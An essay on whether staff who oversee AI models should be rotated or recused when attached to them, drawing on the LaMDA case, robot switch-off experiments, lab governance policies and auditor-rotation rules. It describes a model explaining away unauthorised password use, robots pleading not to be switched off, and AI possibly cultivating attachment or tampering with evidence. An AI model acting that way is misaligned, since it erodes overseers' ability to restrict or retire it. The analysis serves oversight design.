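# Rotating or recusing staff who become attached to the AI systems they oversee

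## What attachment means, and what rotation and recusal do

AI companies employ people to test their systems and decide what those systems may do. Some of these people spend months with a single model and may come to like it, believe its answers too readily, or stake their reputation on it. Audit firms, bank supervisors and courts have long faced a similar problem with attachment to people. The two standard remedies are rotation, which replaces the person after a fixed term, and recusal, which takes the person off a particular decision. It is unclear whether either suits the people who oversee AI systems.

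Suppose an evaluator has worked with one model for eight months. She wrote many of its tests and signed the assessment that allowed an earlier version to be released. In four of the latest two hundred test runs, the model used a password without permission. When she asked the model why, it gave a plausible explanation about ambiguous instructions. She can cut off its access to outside tools until engineers understand the four runs, which would delay a release, or record a minor fault and move on. Her colleagues will probably accept whatever she decides, because she knows the model better than they do.

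She is an overseer, a person whose job includes testing, monitoring, approving, restricting or withdrawing an AI system. Controls are the decisions an overseer can make about a system's permissions, monitoring, release, suspension and retirement, and they come up throughout a model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sealed test environments for models still in research, close monitoring once the company's own staff use a model, and protections against misuse once the public has it.

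*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervening, and lists what each requires. Attachment could impair both. Monitoring requires interpreting signs of trouble, and an overseer's prior beliefs and her view of the downsides of intervening shape how she interprets them. Intervening requires willingness as well as authority and skill. Our evaluator could lose some of her willingness, keep all her authority and skill, and look no different to others.

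### Four sources of bias

Staff are emotionally attached to a system when affection, loyalty or a sense of obligation towards it makes acting against the system harder for them. The evaluator may have enjoyed the model's company during months of testing, and may feel that restricting it over four runs would be unfair. She is attached if restricting the model feels like a betrayal, even if she does not believe it is conscious.

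Professional investment is a stake in a system's success that comes from an overseer's reputation, past decisions, career or pay. An overseer who signed an earlier assessment of the system will have to explain what she missed if she reports a serious fault now. Employers can create this kind of stake even in an overseer who has no feelings about the system, for example by withholding a bonus each time she stops it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that overseers have real authority only if overriding a system does not harm their careers, and gives the example of a workplace that measures people by how much work they complete.

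Financial interest is narrower and means a stake, usually shares, whose value rises or falls with the company's fortunes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. An employee who owns shares in a company that is preparing to go public has a clear reason to want releases to stay on schedule.

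The model's explanation of the four runs may be correct, and an evaluator who is persuaded by a good argument isn't necessarily biased. Refusing to consider anything a model wrote would mean ignoring evidence. But the explanation comes from the system being evaluated, and a system that writes convincing explanations may not write accurate ones. One sensible check is to ask whether a colleague who saw the records of the four runs, but not the explanation, would make the same decision. If not, the decision depends on the explanation, and somebody should verify the explanation independently.

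People can also defer to a system without being persuaded by it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites 1999 research in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present, and 2020 research in which dermatologists were less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Neither finding depends on affection for the system or on arguments from it. Some of what looks like attachment in an overseer may be this more ordinary habit of deference, and a remedy for one may not fix the other.

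Some kinds of attachment are easier for an outsider to see than others. Financial interest is the easiest, since contracts and share registers record it. Professional investment leaves a partial record. The files show who built the tests and who signed the last approval, but not how much having signed it influences the evaluator. Emotional attachment leaves almost no evidence unless she talks about it, and she may not have noticed it herself. Persuasion is also hard to detect. A company can log everything that passes between evaluator and model, which is a fuller record than anyone has of a lunch between a banker and a bank supervisor, but an outsider who reads the log still has to guess whether the model's argument persuaded her.

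Written conflict-of-interest rules tend to cover what outsiders can check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risk, bars the outside reviewers of its risk reports from holding a financial interest in the company. The bar extends to everyone above them in their own organisation's reporting chain, and it also covers family ties, romantic ties or a shared home with anyone at Anthropic. The policy adds that reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. These rules do not mention a reviewer's relationship with the model.

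Such a rule would be hard to write, but a company could look for the problem indirectly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) discusses canaries, known items planted in a stream of work to reveal hidden failures. The company could respond to missed canaries with a break, retraining or a change of duties. Canaries reveal lapses whatever the cause, so they could detect those due to attachment as readily as those due to fatigue. They suit people who make many small decisions, but an evaluator who helps decide on two or three releases a year makes too few to measure this way.

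### Capture by a company and capture by a system

An overseer is captured when it serves the interests of the party it oversees instead of those the oversight exists to protect. In familiar cases, an auditor goes easy on a client, or a bank supervisor starts to see things as the bank's managers do. AI companies present the same risk. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, and experts have raised concerns about how this affects the reviewers' independence, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, accepts no payment for the work, but Boston 25 News reported that it receives access and computing credit from the companies. It uses these for its research as well as its evaluations. An organisation in that position has something to lose by offending the companies, even if it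 never lets this affect a finding.

An overseer could also come to serve the AI system itself, making decisions that keep it running and unrestricted at the expense of the people a restriction would protect. This can happen even if the system doesn't want anything. Suppose a developer trains a model to be agreeable, and it behaves that way towards its evaluator for eight months. If she then hesitates to restrict it, she has moved towards capture, even though neither she, the developer nor the model planned it.

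An AI system could also conceivably cultivate attachment on purpose, and Anthropic takes that possibility seriously in its policy. The policy describes a threshold at which AI systems could do much of the research and analysis behind a risk assessment and might have strong capabilities for deception and manipulation. Anthropic says analysts should then weigh the possibility that AI systems have tampered with much of the key evidence. That passage is about evidence, but an overseer's opinion of a model is also a kind of evidence, and she forms it largely from the model's output.

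Most of the older experience with rotation and recusal concerns people and firms, so it applies directly to capture by the company but only by analogy to capture by the system. A safeguard against one may not protect against the other. Embedded evaluators, for example, belong to an outside organisation but work inside an AI company to assess its systems and safety practices. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the firm they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator can meet all of these conditions and still spend every working day with Claude. Similarly, a company that moves an employee from one of its models to another weakens her tie to the first model, but she still has a financial interest in the company if she owns its shares.

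### How rotation and recusal differ

Rotation replaces everyone in an oversight post after a term fixed in advance, whether or not they have shown bias. No one has to accuse an overseer of anything or look into her feelings, which is a major advantage because attachment is so hard to see. But rotation also removes overseers whose judgement was sound, along with everything they had learned.

Recusal withdraws a person from a particular decision because of a conflict of interest or doubtful impartiality. It depends on that person's connection to that decision. For example, an evaluator may have signed an earlier assessment that a new finding puts in question. She may step aside voluntarily, or a superior or a separate body may require it. Courts have developed legal tests for when a judge must step aside. A recused evaluator keeps her post, and the organisation loses her judgement only on that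 matter. But that may be the matter on which it needs her most, and the conflict may come to light a week before a release, with nobody ready to take over.

Recusal therefore depends on somebody noticing the conflict. It handles share ownership well, but for affection it relies on the evaluator to report herself, and the more attached she is, the less likely she may be to think she has anything to report. Rotation doesn't require anyone to notice a conflict, but it is slow to remove one that exists at the start of a term. If an evaluator already owns shares in the company when she starts, a three-year limit would leave that conflict in place for three years. Organisations can combine recusal and rotation, and they can add a cooling-off period during which a former overseer may not return to the same post or work for the overseen party.

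"Rotation" also has a milder meaning in writing about AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* uses it for moving people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI assistance, to prevent fatigue and "cognitive surrender" after long exposure. According to the paper, such measures keep working as an overseer's judgement gets worse because they don't depend on that judgement in the moment. This also applies to attached staff, but the paper's remedy for tiredness may not work for them. A tired person recovers over a weekend, but there is no obvious reason to expect loyalty to fade as quickly.

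### Losing authority without losing a voice

Rotation and recusal take away a person's authority over the controls, but they don't have to take away the right to speak. The evaluator who steps aside can still hand over her test results, explain what the four runs looked like, and argue in writing that the fault is minor, but she no longer makes the decision. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) make a related distinction between control, which acts on a system directly to prevent failures, and oversight, which more often watches, reviews and corrects afterwards. They use a definition of control from the management literature, the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Someone who is rotated or recused can give up that capacity and still watch the system.

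This softens the main objection to removing people, which is that their knowledge is wasted. But it also brings back some of the problem, because a new decision-maker who knows little about the model will rely on her predecessor's briefing, including any bias in it. It probably helps if the predecessor discloses her stake and puts her advice in writing, and if the new decision-maker reads the raw results before the advice. Splitting the job may also diffuse responsibility, a risk Gaube and colleagues found when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers.

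The longer an overseer works with a system, the better she knows it, but she may also become more reluctant to act against it. Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight means little unless the overseer understands the system's inputs and outputs, its components and how they interact, and how it responds to different kinds of change. She can put some of this knowledge in a handover note, but her successor may need months to develop a sense of which strange results come from a broken test and which from a broken model. Until then, the company has an overseer with full authority who doesn't understand the system well. How long a term should last depends on whether the overseer's understanding or her reluctance grows faster.

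### Who holds the controls today

At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft a risk report. Under the version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on the assessment and on any plans to develop or deploy a model. They report their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body designed by Anthropic to insulate its trustees from financial interest in the company (*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*). The board and the Trust must give explicit approval only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add little to risks that other developers already create. Since April 2026 the Trust has also had the power to approve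 the choice of outside reviewers, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026).

OpenAI separates advice from authority more openly. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with the company's legal duties, refers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how it governs deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so these arrangements may change.

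Under these rules, an evaluator who had spent eight months on the model would not make the final decision on its release at either company. She may be able to halt a test or narrow a permission, but she influences the large decisions through the evidence she supplies and how she describes it. A rule that took authority only from people like her would leave that influence in place and would not cover the executives who make the final decision. They may rarely spend long with the model, but their careers and reputations depend on it. Anthropic's policy sets no fixed term for the Responsible Scaling Officer. Its closest provision to recusal requires that at least one board member receive any staff report of a policy breach that concerns the officer's own conduct.

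## A Google tester, the users of GPT-4o, and experiments on switching machines off

Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, tested the conversational AI system LaMDA and came to believe that it was a person. Google put him on leave in June 2022 and dismissed him the following month. We know a good deal about how his view changed because he described it to executives, colleagues and journalists. But his case is an imperfect test of rotation and recusal because Google did not remove him for being attached to LaMDA, and he had little authority over it.

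### How Lemoine came to believe in LaMDA

Lemoine was never on the team that built LaMDA. In a 2023 interview with Futurism, he said he had tried out the lab's systems since 2016 and had once shown its engineers how to use his algorithm for reducing bias. In 2021 Google was assessing whether LaMDA was safe enough to use in products. The safety team could not find anyone internally to help with bias, so it asked around, and Lemoine's manager offered him. For one quarter, evaluating LaMDA was part of his job. He tried a range of conversations and activities with it, noted anything problematic, and gave his notes to the builders so they could fix the training data or retrain the system.

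In some of this testing, Lemoine asked LaMDA questions to see whether its answers showed prejudice against particular faiths, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot* (2022), which carried his NPR interview. Lemoine, who says he is a Christian mystic priest, then held further conversations with LaMDA out of personal interest. In one, LaMDA generated the claim that it had a soul. Other answers described meditation, loneliness and a fear of being turned off. Lemoine said he began to think the system might have a soul, and that it wasn't for him to tell God where souls could go.

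Most experts who commented thought Lemoine was wrong. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told NPR that it is easy to fool a person this way, and compared the effect to seeing a face in the moon. According to Deccan Herald, Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and reached a different conclusion. Lemoine had studied language generation for his master's degree, so technical knowledge evidently doesn't protect everyone from this effect.

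In April 2022 Lemoine sent executives a document titled "Is LaMDA sentient?", according to The Irish Times' *Google engineer put on leave after saying AI chatbot has become sentient* (2022). He told senior managers he believed LaMDA was a child of seven or eight, and wanted Google to seek its consent before running experiments on it. He told NPR that one vice president laughed at him. Deccan Herald reported that Google suggested he take mental health leave, and Lemoine said the human resources department repeatedly questioned his sanity.

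He then talked to representatives of the US House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. He also gave a senator's office documents that he said were evidence of religious discrimination by Google and its technology. Accounts differ on how a lawyer became involved. The Irish Times listed an attempt to hire a lawyer for LaMDA among the "aggressive" moves that preceded his leave. In *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022), Lemoine said that LaMDA asked for a lawyer, that he invited one to his house, and that LaMDA "chose to retain his services" after a conversation. He also said that Google sent a cease-and-desist letter once the lawyer began making filings, which Google denied.

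Just before his leave began, Lemoine wrote to about 200 colleagues on a machine learning mailing list. He called LaMDA "a sweet kid" and asked them to take good care of it while he was away. Google's suspension cut off his access to LaMDA, and he later wrote on his blog that he missed it. He was emotionally attached by the definition used here, because he felt both affection for LaMDA and an obligation to act on its behalf.

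### Google's grounds for removing him

Google said it put Lemoine on leave over confidentiality, but news reports disagree about which disclosure prompted the decision. The Irish Times, carrying a report from the Guardian, said Google acted after Lemoine published transcripts of his conversations with LaMDA. South China Morning Post's *Google suspends engineer who publicly claimed he interacted with a sentient AI* reports that Google suspended him for sharing confidential information with third parties and that he went public afterwards. The dates favour the second account. Lemoine announced his leave in a post on 6 June, according to CNN (2022), and Michigan Public's report of 16 June says he made his claims public the weekend before.

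When Google dismissed him in July, it told CNN that he had persistently violated "clear employment and data security policies", including the duty to safeguard product information. It also called his claims about LaMDA "wholly unfounded" and said it had reviewed them extensively. Google had said earlier that its review team included ethicists and technologists.

So Google treated Lemoine's belief as a claim to check and his disclosures as misconduct. It never publicly argued that a tester who loves a system should stop testing it. Nothing in these statements suggests that he would have lost his job if he had kept his belief within the company, though it's unclear from them whether he would have kept his access to LaMDA.

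Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two AI ethics researchers who had left Google in 2020 and 2021 after disputes with the company, said they had warned it that people could come to believe such technology was sentient. Mitchell expected more cases like Lemoine's and did not expect people to agree any time soon about who was right.

### What rotation or recusal would have changed

A rule that took away Lemoine's control over LaMDA would have removed very little, because he does not describe having any power to release it, restrict it or shut it down. Like the evaluator with the four worrying test runs, he had influence mainly through the evidence he supplied, and his reports could lead the builders to retrain LaMDA. He acted on LaMDA's behalf entirely by communicating with people, including through the document for executives and the involvement of a lawyer.

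Rotation would probably have come too late or made no difference. Lemoine's assignment to evaluate LaMDA for bias lasted a single quarter, which is already short for an oversight post. The Irish Times reported that he had been working on the system since the autumn of 2021, and by the following April he was telling executives it was sentient. A one-year limit would not have removed him until months later. The conversations that changed his mind were also outside the assigned test. To prevent them, Google would have had to stop him from chatting with LaMDA for his own interest during the assignment and end his access when it finished.

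It is also hard to set the length of a fixed term from Lemoine's case, because hundreds of his colleagues used the same system without reaching his conclusion. Some may have spent only a few minutes with it, so the comparison isn't fair. Still, a term short enough to rotate Lemoine out in time would also have removed many people who had no such problem.

Recusal fits the facts better. Google didn't have to detect Lemoine's attachment, because he announced it in writing to the company's leadership. From April, Google could have taken him off any decision about LaMDA while continuing to read his reports. But it would have had to say what the conflict was. If Lemoine's view was a conclusion he had drawn from evidence, it would be odd to disqualify him for it, and courts have faced the same question about judges. His wish to act as LaMDA's protector would be easier to defend as a ground for recusal,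 since it would have given him a reason to resist a restriction whatever the test results were.

I doubt that recusal would have kept him from going to a senator or a lawyer. He already felt that the company was not taking him seriously, and being formally taken off LaMDA might have confirmed that feeling. An organisation that recuses someone for attachment needs a way to hear that person's concerns afterwards, or the person may take them outside the organisation.

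Lemoine raised a concern worth hearing. He told Futurism that he had warned Google about LaMDA's tendency to psychoanalyse people. LaMDA's training had rewarded it for helping users with their needs, and in his view it had come to treat mental health as the most important one. He considered this dangerous because distressed people would predictably turn to chatbots that could not handle them well. He also said that Google abandoned a release planned for autumn 2022 partly because of safety concerns he had raised, though this rests on his account alone. But none of these reports suggests that he softened his findings about bias, and by 2023 he was leaning towards shelving human-like AI for about thirty years.

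His attachment therefore seems to have affected only some controls. He resisted experiments on LaMDA without its consent and would presumably have fought its deletion, but he had no evident wish to hurry it into products. An employee with shares in the company might have the opposite bias. A company that knows which kind of attachment an employee has could recuse her from decisions about retraining or retirement and still let her decide whether a product is ready for the public.

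### Experiments with robots that ask to stay on

Lemoine is a single case, and his religious beliefs may have made him unusually open to the idea that LaMDA had a soul. But experiments with robots show that ordinary people can develop a much milder reluctance to switch a machine off after only a few minutes with it.

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (2007), Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues asked people to play a code-breaking game with the iCat, a robot 38 centimetres tall with a movable face. For eight minutes, the robot suggested which colours to try. Some participants got clever suggestions and others got poor ones. The robot was also either agreeable, politely asking whether it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn, which made four groups in all.

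Participants knew beforehand that they would have to switch the robot off and that doing so would permanently erase its memory and personality. When the experimenter gave the instruction by walkie-talkie, the robot began pleading to stay on. The participant had to turn a dial to switch it off, and the robot's speech slowed as the dial moved. The researchers measured the time from the instruction until the dial reached the off position.

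| How the robot behaved | Participants | Average time to switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Clever and agreeable | 8 | 34.5 seconds |
| Poor suggestions, agreeable | 11 | 17.7 seconds |
| Clever, disagreeable | 8 | 15.3 seconds |
| Poor suggestions, disagreeable | 11 | 11.8 seconds |

Both qualities had a statistically significant effect on hesitation. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that people saw the clever, agreeable robot as more alive, but people may have lingered out of curiosity about what an entertaining robot would say next. The groups were small, and times in the clever and agreeable group varied widely, so one or two slow participants could have raised its average considerably. The researchers urged great care with the results. All 38 participants whose data they analysed switched the robot off.

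Since the robot pleaded with everybody, this experiment couldn't show what effect the pleading had. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, isolated that effect. Their 85 participants spent about ten minutes with a robot, drawing up a weekly schedule and playing a question-and-answer game. They believed they were helping to test a new algorithm, but an experimenter in another room controlled the interaction. With half the groups the robot behaved socially, in a manner meant to mimic a human, and with the others it stuck to the task like a machine. At the end, participants could choose whether to switch the robot off, and it either objected or stayed silent.

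People were more inclined to leave the robot on when it objected. They found it less likeable if it had behaved like a machine earlier, and because they liked it less, they felt less stress after deciding whether to switch it off. This is close to what we would expect from emotional attachment, since liking a machine makes acting against it more unpleasant.

Horstmann and colleagues expected people to hesitate longest before switching off a sociable robot that objected, but they hesitated longest when a machine-like robot objected. The researchers suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had formed of the robot. If so, a company can't remove the problem just by making its systems less friendly. An evaluator who has worked for months with a businesslike model might be caught off guard the first time it generates an objection to a restriction.

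### Reluctance under instruction

When Bartneck and colleagues told people to switch a robot off, everyone obeyed despite its pleading. Horstmann and colleagues let people choose, and the robot's objection persuaded some of them to leave it on. The studies also used different procedures, so the instruction may not explain the different results.

However, Horstmann and colleagues review earlier studies that suggest the same thing. In one, researchers repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants give a learner what appear to be increasingly strong electric shocks, but used a robot as the learner. Although the participants felt compassion for the robot and were uncomfortable, all of them went up to the maximum voltage, compared with 40% in the corresponding experiment with a human learner. In another study, all the participants obeyed an instruction to destroy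 a small robot with a hammer, and most giggled or laughed as they did it, though the robot looked more like an insect than a companion.

People can apparently feel for a machine and still act against it when told to. This suggests that AI companies could leave attached staff in their posts and limit their discretion with rules set in advance. A rule written before testing began could have required the evaluator in the earlier example to cut off the model's tools after the first unauthorised use of a password. She might still have felt bad about it, but she would have had less room to act on the feeling. Such rules don't cover unforeseen faults, though, and much of an evaluator's value lies in judging those.

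We should be cautious about applying these results to AI companies. In Horstmann and colleagues' study, 96.5% of participants were students, and the average age was under 23. Most participants in the 2007 experiment had some connection with Eindhoven University of Technology. None of them oversaw AI systems for a living, had signed an earlier approval or had anything to lose professionally. They met a robot once, for ten minutes or less, and the experimenters controlled what it did. A professional evaluator has more practice at distrusting a system's output, but also has far more time to grow fond of the system.

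The measurements also have little bearing on her work. A delay of 23 seconds hardly matters when a company is deciding over several weeks whether to release a model, though it could matter to somebody who monitors a system in real time and has to stop it before it does damage. In slower decisions, the danger is that a reluctant overseer has time to find respectable reasons for doing nothing, which cannot be measured by timing how long people hesitate.

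### Looking for attachment in conversation logs

These experimenters had no records comparable to the logs an AI company can keep of its evaluators' conversations with a model. Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025), in *AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with*, tested whether a language model could detect a parasocial relationship, a one-sided bond with a persona that cannot return it, from such conversations. Their method was meant for the public, particularly vulnerable chatbot users, but a company could try it on its staff.

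The researchers used Claude to write thirty conversations between a user and a chatbot. A parasocial relationship developed in ten, the chatbot flattered the user without such a relationship in ten, and the other ten contained neither. Claude Opus 4.1 then read each conversation one message at a time, judging it five times at every step. When the researchers required all five judgements to agree, the method identified all ten parasocial conversations, after 2.2 exchanges on average, with no false alarms.

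It became less reliable when they required fewer votes. With a majority of three votes, it wrongly flagged six of the ten flattering conversations. With a single vote, it flagged nine of them, plus three of the ten ordinary ones. A chatbot's flattery seems easy to mistake for a user's attachment.

This falls far short of a test for attached evaluators. No human took part, and the model that wrote the conversations came from the same family as the one that judged them, which may have made the examples unusually easy to recognise. Real attachment may also grow too slowly to show up in twenty messages. Evaluators would be harder still to monitor because their work often involves pretending. Someone who tests how a model responds to lonely users has to write like a lonely user, so a monitor would have to distinguish test messages from sincere ones.

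The method might have picked up Lemoine's later conversations about souls and meditation if he held them on a system Google was logging, but Google would still have had to decide how to respond. After a flag, a manager could reasonably talk to the evaluator or ask a colleague to repeat her assessment. Taking away her authority because of a flag alone would be harsh, and staff who expected it might stop having the long, unscripted conversations in which some faults first appear. If the monitor and the model under test came from the same developer, somebody would also have to check that the monitor wasn't biased towards that model.

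### When users are attached to a model

Attachment can affect a company's decisions even if none of its staff feel it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

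Retiring a model is one of the controls, and here people with no formal authority over it got a decision reversed, at least for a time. Customers can have good reasons to want a product back, such as work that depends on it, and a company that withdraws something without notice may simply have made a mistake, so the restoration doesn't prove capture. But if OpenAI had wanted to withdraw the model because of a safety fault, the same customers would probably have complained just as loudly, and the executives would have had revenue to think about. Replacing those executives would not help much, since their successors would face the same customers.

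Anthropic has tried to make retirement less final. In November 2025 it committed to preserving the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they express, but not to act on them. After retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept offering the model to paying users.

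Keeping a model's weights could make it easier for an attached overseer to retire it. Participants in Bartneck and colleagues' experiment believed that turning the dial would destroy the robot's personality forever, whereas someone who retires a Claude model knows that the company can bring it back. Continued access to a retired model consoles users who are fond of it, but if the model were retired for a dangerous fault, leaving it available would defeat the purpose.

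The interviews carry a different risk. They give a model a formal occasion to generate an objection to its own retirement, and an objection from the robot made Horstmann and colleagues' participants more inclined to leave it on. Anthropic may have good reasons to interview its models, particularly if it is unsure whether they have interests that matter morally. It could still keep the interview separate from the safety decision. People who have not worked closely with the model could first decide whether a fault requires its withdrawal, and the model's stated preferences could then influence only how the company withdraws it.

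## Compulsory rotation of company auditors

Lawmakers in the United States and Europe already require company auditors to hand over to people who know the company less well. Auditors oversee a company's published accounts by checking whether they follow accounting rules. Investors and lenders rely on an auditor's opinion, but the audited company pays for it. After fifteen years with one client, an auditor may be friendly with its finance director, have approved most of its accounting methods, and hope for many more years of fees.

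Auditors call one part of this problem the familiarity threat, the risk that long acquaintance with a client makes them too trusting or sympathetic. Bamber and Iyer (2007), in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, note that in 2000 the Independence Standards Board, an American standard-setter, listed familiarity among five threats to auditors' independence. They add that auditors also need familiarity to understand a client. A person who has spent months evaluating one AI model faces the same difficulty.

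### Replacing the partner or the whole firm

After accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies, the U.S. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 203 applies to partners, the senior accountants who lead audits for a firm. As reprinted by McGraw Hill, it bars a firm from auditing a listed company if the lead partner or the reviewing partner has worked on that company's audit in each of the previous five fiscal years. Taken literally, this would let a partner return after missing a single year.

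The SEC, which regulates American securities markets, added detail to the rule in 2003, limiting partners to five or seven consecutive years, depending on their role, and allowing an exemption for some small firms. Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011) reports that the SEC's rules also impose cooling-off periods, which last five years for a lead partner. The audit firm can keep the client indefinitely. According to Treasury & Risk, Congress required rotation of partners but not firms after heavy lobbying by the accounting industry.

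The European Union went further in Regulation 537/2014, which limits how long both partners and firms can audit "public-interest entities", a category that includes listed companies, banks and insurers. An audit firm may serve one of these entities for at most ten years, and individual countries can set a shorter limit. The regulation's preamble gives the familiarity threat as the reason for the cap, in a passage quoted in guidelines from the CEAOB, the committee of European audit regulators.

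| Who must leave | Longest continuous service | Time away |
|---|---|---|
| US lead and reviewing partners | 5 years | 5 years |
| Other US team members under the rule | 7 years | 2 years |
| EU key audit partners | 7 years | 3 years |
| EU audit firms | 10 years, extendable to 20 or 24 | 4 years |

The extensions weaken the European cap considerably. A country may let an audit firm stay for up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids when the original term ends, or up to 24 years if two or more firms then share the audit and sign a joint report. A regulator can grant another two years in exceptional cases. By 2022, 18 European countries allowed an extension after competitive bidding, and 15 of them allowed 10 extra years, according to Accountancy Europe (2022).

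An incumbent firm that wins the bidding has shown it can compete on price and quality, but it knows the company's managers just as well as before. It may also have tried harder to please them as the contest approached. In a country with a twenty-year limit, a firm that first audited a company's accounts for 2016 could still be auditing them for 2035. The European Union also phased the rule in for older relationships. Firms that had already served a client for between 11 and 20 years when the regulation took effect could renew until June 2023.

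The regulation also includes rules to preserve knowledge when auditors change. Audit firms must rotate their most senior staff one at a time, so that the whole team doesn't leave at once. A departing firm must give its successor access to the information it sent to regulators and to its reports to the company's audit committee, the part of the board that deals with the auditor. An AI company could stagger its evaluators' terms in the same way, so that somebody on the team always remembers how the model behaved in earlier tests.

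### How honest auditors could come to misjudge

A time limit makes more sense for an honest auditor whose judgement worsens gradually than for a corrupt one, who can do plenty of damage in a year. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argued that the honest auditor is the usual case, and called the gradual process "moral seduction". In their view, most professionals don't notice the pressures that build up on them to favour a client, so they sincerely deny being biased.

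They illustrate the process with a four-year example. In the first year, an auditor lets a client keep an accounting practice that is barely permissible. In the second year, the client goes slightly too far, and the auditor overlooks it because objecting would cast doubt on her earlier decision. In the third year, she approves accounts that clearly break the rules, hoping the client will fix the problem before the next audit. By the fourth year, she and the client are covering up what they did.

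Each time an auditor approves a company's accounts, it becomes more embarrassing for them to refuse the next set. The evaluator with the four worrying test runs has the same kind of professional stake, because she signed the assessment of an earlier version of the system.

Moore and colleagues also draw on research showing that people are more willing to endorse somebody else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. Auditors usually judge proposals rather than make them, because the company prepares the accounts and the auditor decides whether they are acceptable. An evaluator who asks a model to explain its behaviour and then decides whether the explanation is good enough is in a similar position.

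Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, shows how close auditors can become to their clients. When American regulators proposed to restrict the consulting work that auditors could sell to their clients, Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, sent the head of the SEC a letter defending Andersen's role as both auditor and consultant. According to Moore and colleagues, Andersen's lead partner on the Enron audit wrote the letter. Andersen also had an internal group responsible for holding its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders could overrule the group's recommendations, and did so on Enron.

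Moore and colleagues concluded that a company should hire an audit firm for a fixed period, perhaps five years, with no power to dismiss it, and then switch to a different firm. They also recommended that auditors sell no other services to the companies they audit, take no jobs with them, and make their own assessments instead of approving the client's. The board's audit committee would choose the auditor.

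### An experiment with former Andersen auditors

Some of the same researchers tested whether working for a company is enough to bias professional auditors. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, recruited 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms that dominate the market. Nine of the auditors later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and decided whether the company's accounting was acceptable. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the others imagined working for an outside investor considering buying into it.

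Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time on average, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor, a statistically significant difference (p = .037). When the auditors made their own valuations, those on the company's side also gave more favourable figures, but this difference was not significant. Neither age nor years of experience affected the results.

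Eight percentage points may be an underestimate, because the auditors had good reason to be strict. They had all recently moved from Andersen after its collapse, several worried that its fate would reflect badly on them, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". But the cases were hypothetical, and nobody had to face a client or sign off on anything, so it's hard to say how large the effect would be in a real audit.

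The experiment supports the claim that bias can arise without corruption, but it also weakens the argument for rotation. These auditors had no history with the companies and had approved nothing in earlier years, yet they became more lenient within minutes of reading who had hired them. If much of the bias comes from working for the company, a new auditor will have it on her first day, and replacing auditors every five years won't remove it.

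A further experiment by Moore and colleagues tested whether people could set a bias aside when they had a reason to. In groups of four, a buyer and a seller negotiated over a company, each with an adviser. The advisers valued the company publicly, then gave the experimenters a private estimate that was meant to be as impartial as possible. A panel of finance and accounting professors had valued the company at $14 million, and advisers earned an extra $3 if their private estimate was within $3 million of that figure. The private estimates were still biased towards the adviser's own side, which suggests that the advisers believed what they had said in public.

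Three dollars is a weak incentive, and the participants were not professionals. But if the finding holds for overseers, asking an attached evaluator for her honest private opinion will not reliably correct her report.

The accounting scholar Mark Nelson argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before reforming the auditing system. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform, and that the auditing industry had exploited such arguments to protect its income. They make a reasonable point about who benefits from delay, but they don't show that rotation in particular would work.

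### Auditors who identify with their clients

Researchers have also tried to measure auditors' attachment to their clients. Auditors "identify" with a client when they come to see themselves partly as belonging to it, so that its interests feel like their own. Bamber and Iyer modelled this relationship in practising auditors. Öhman and Svanberg (2015) summarise this American research as showing that auditors who identify more strongly with a client are more inclined to accept its accounting uncritically.

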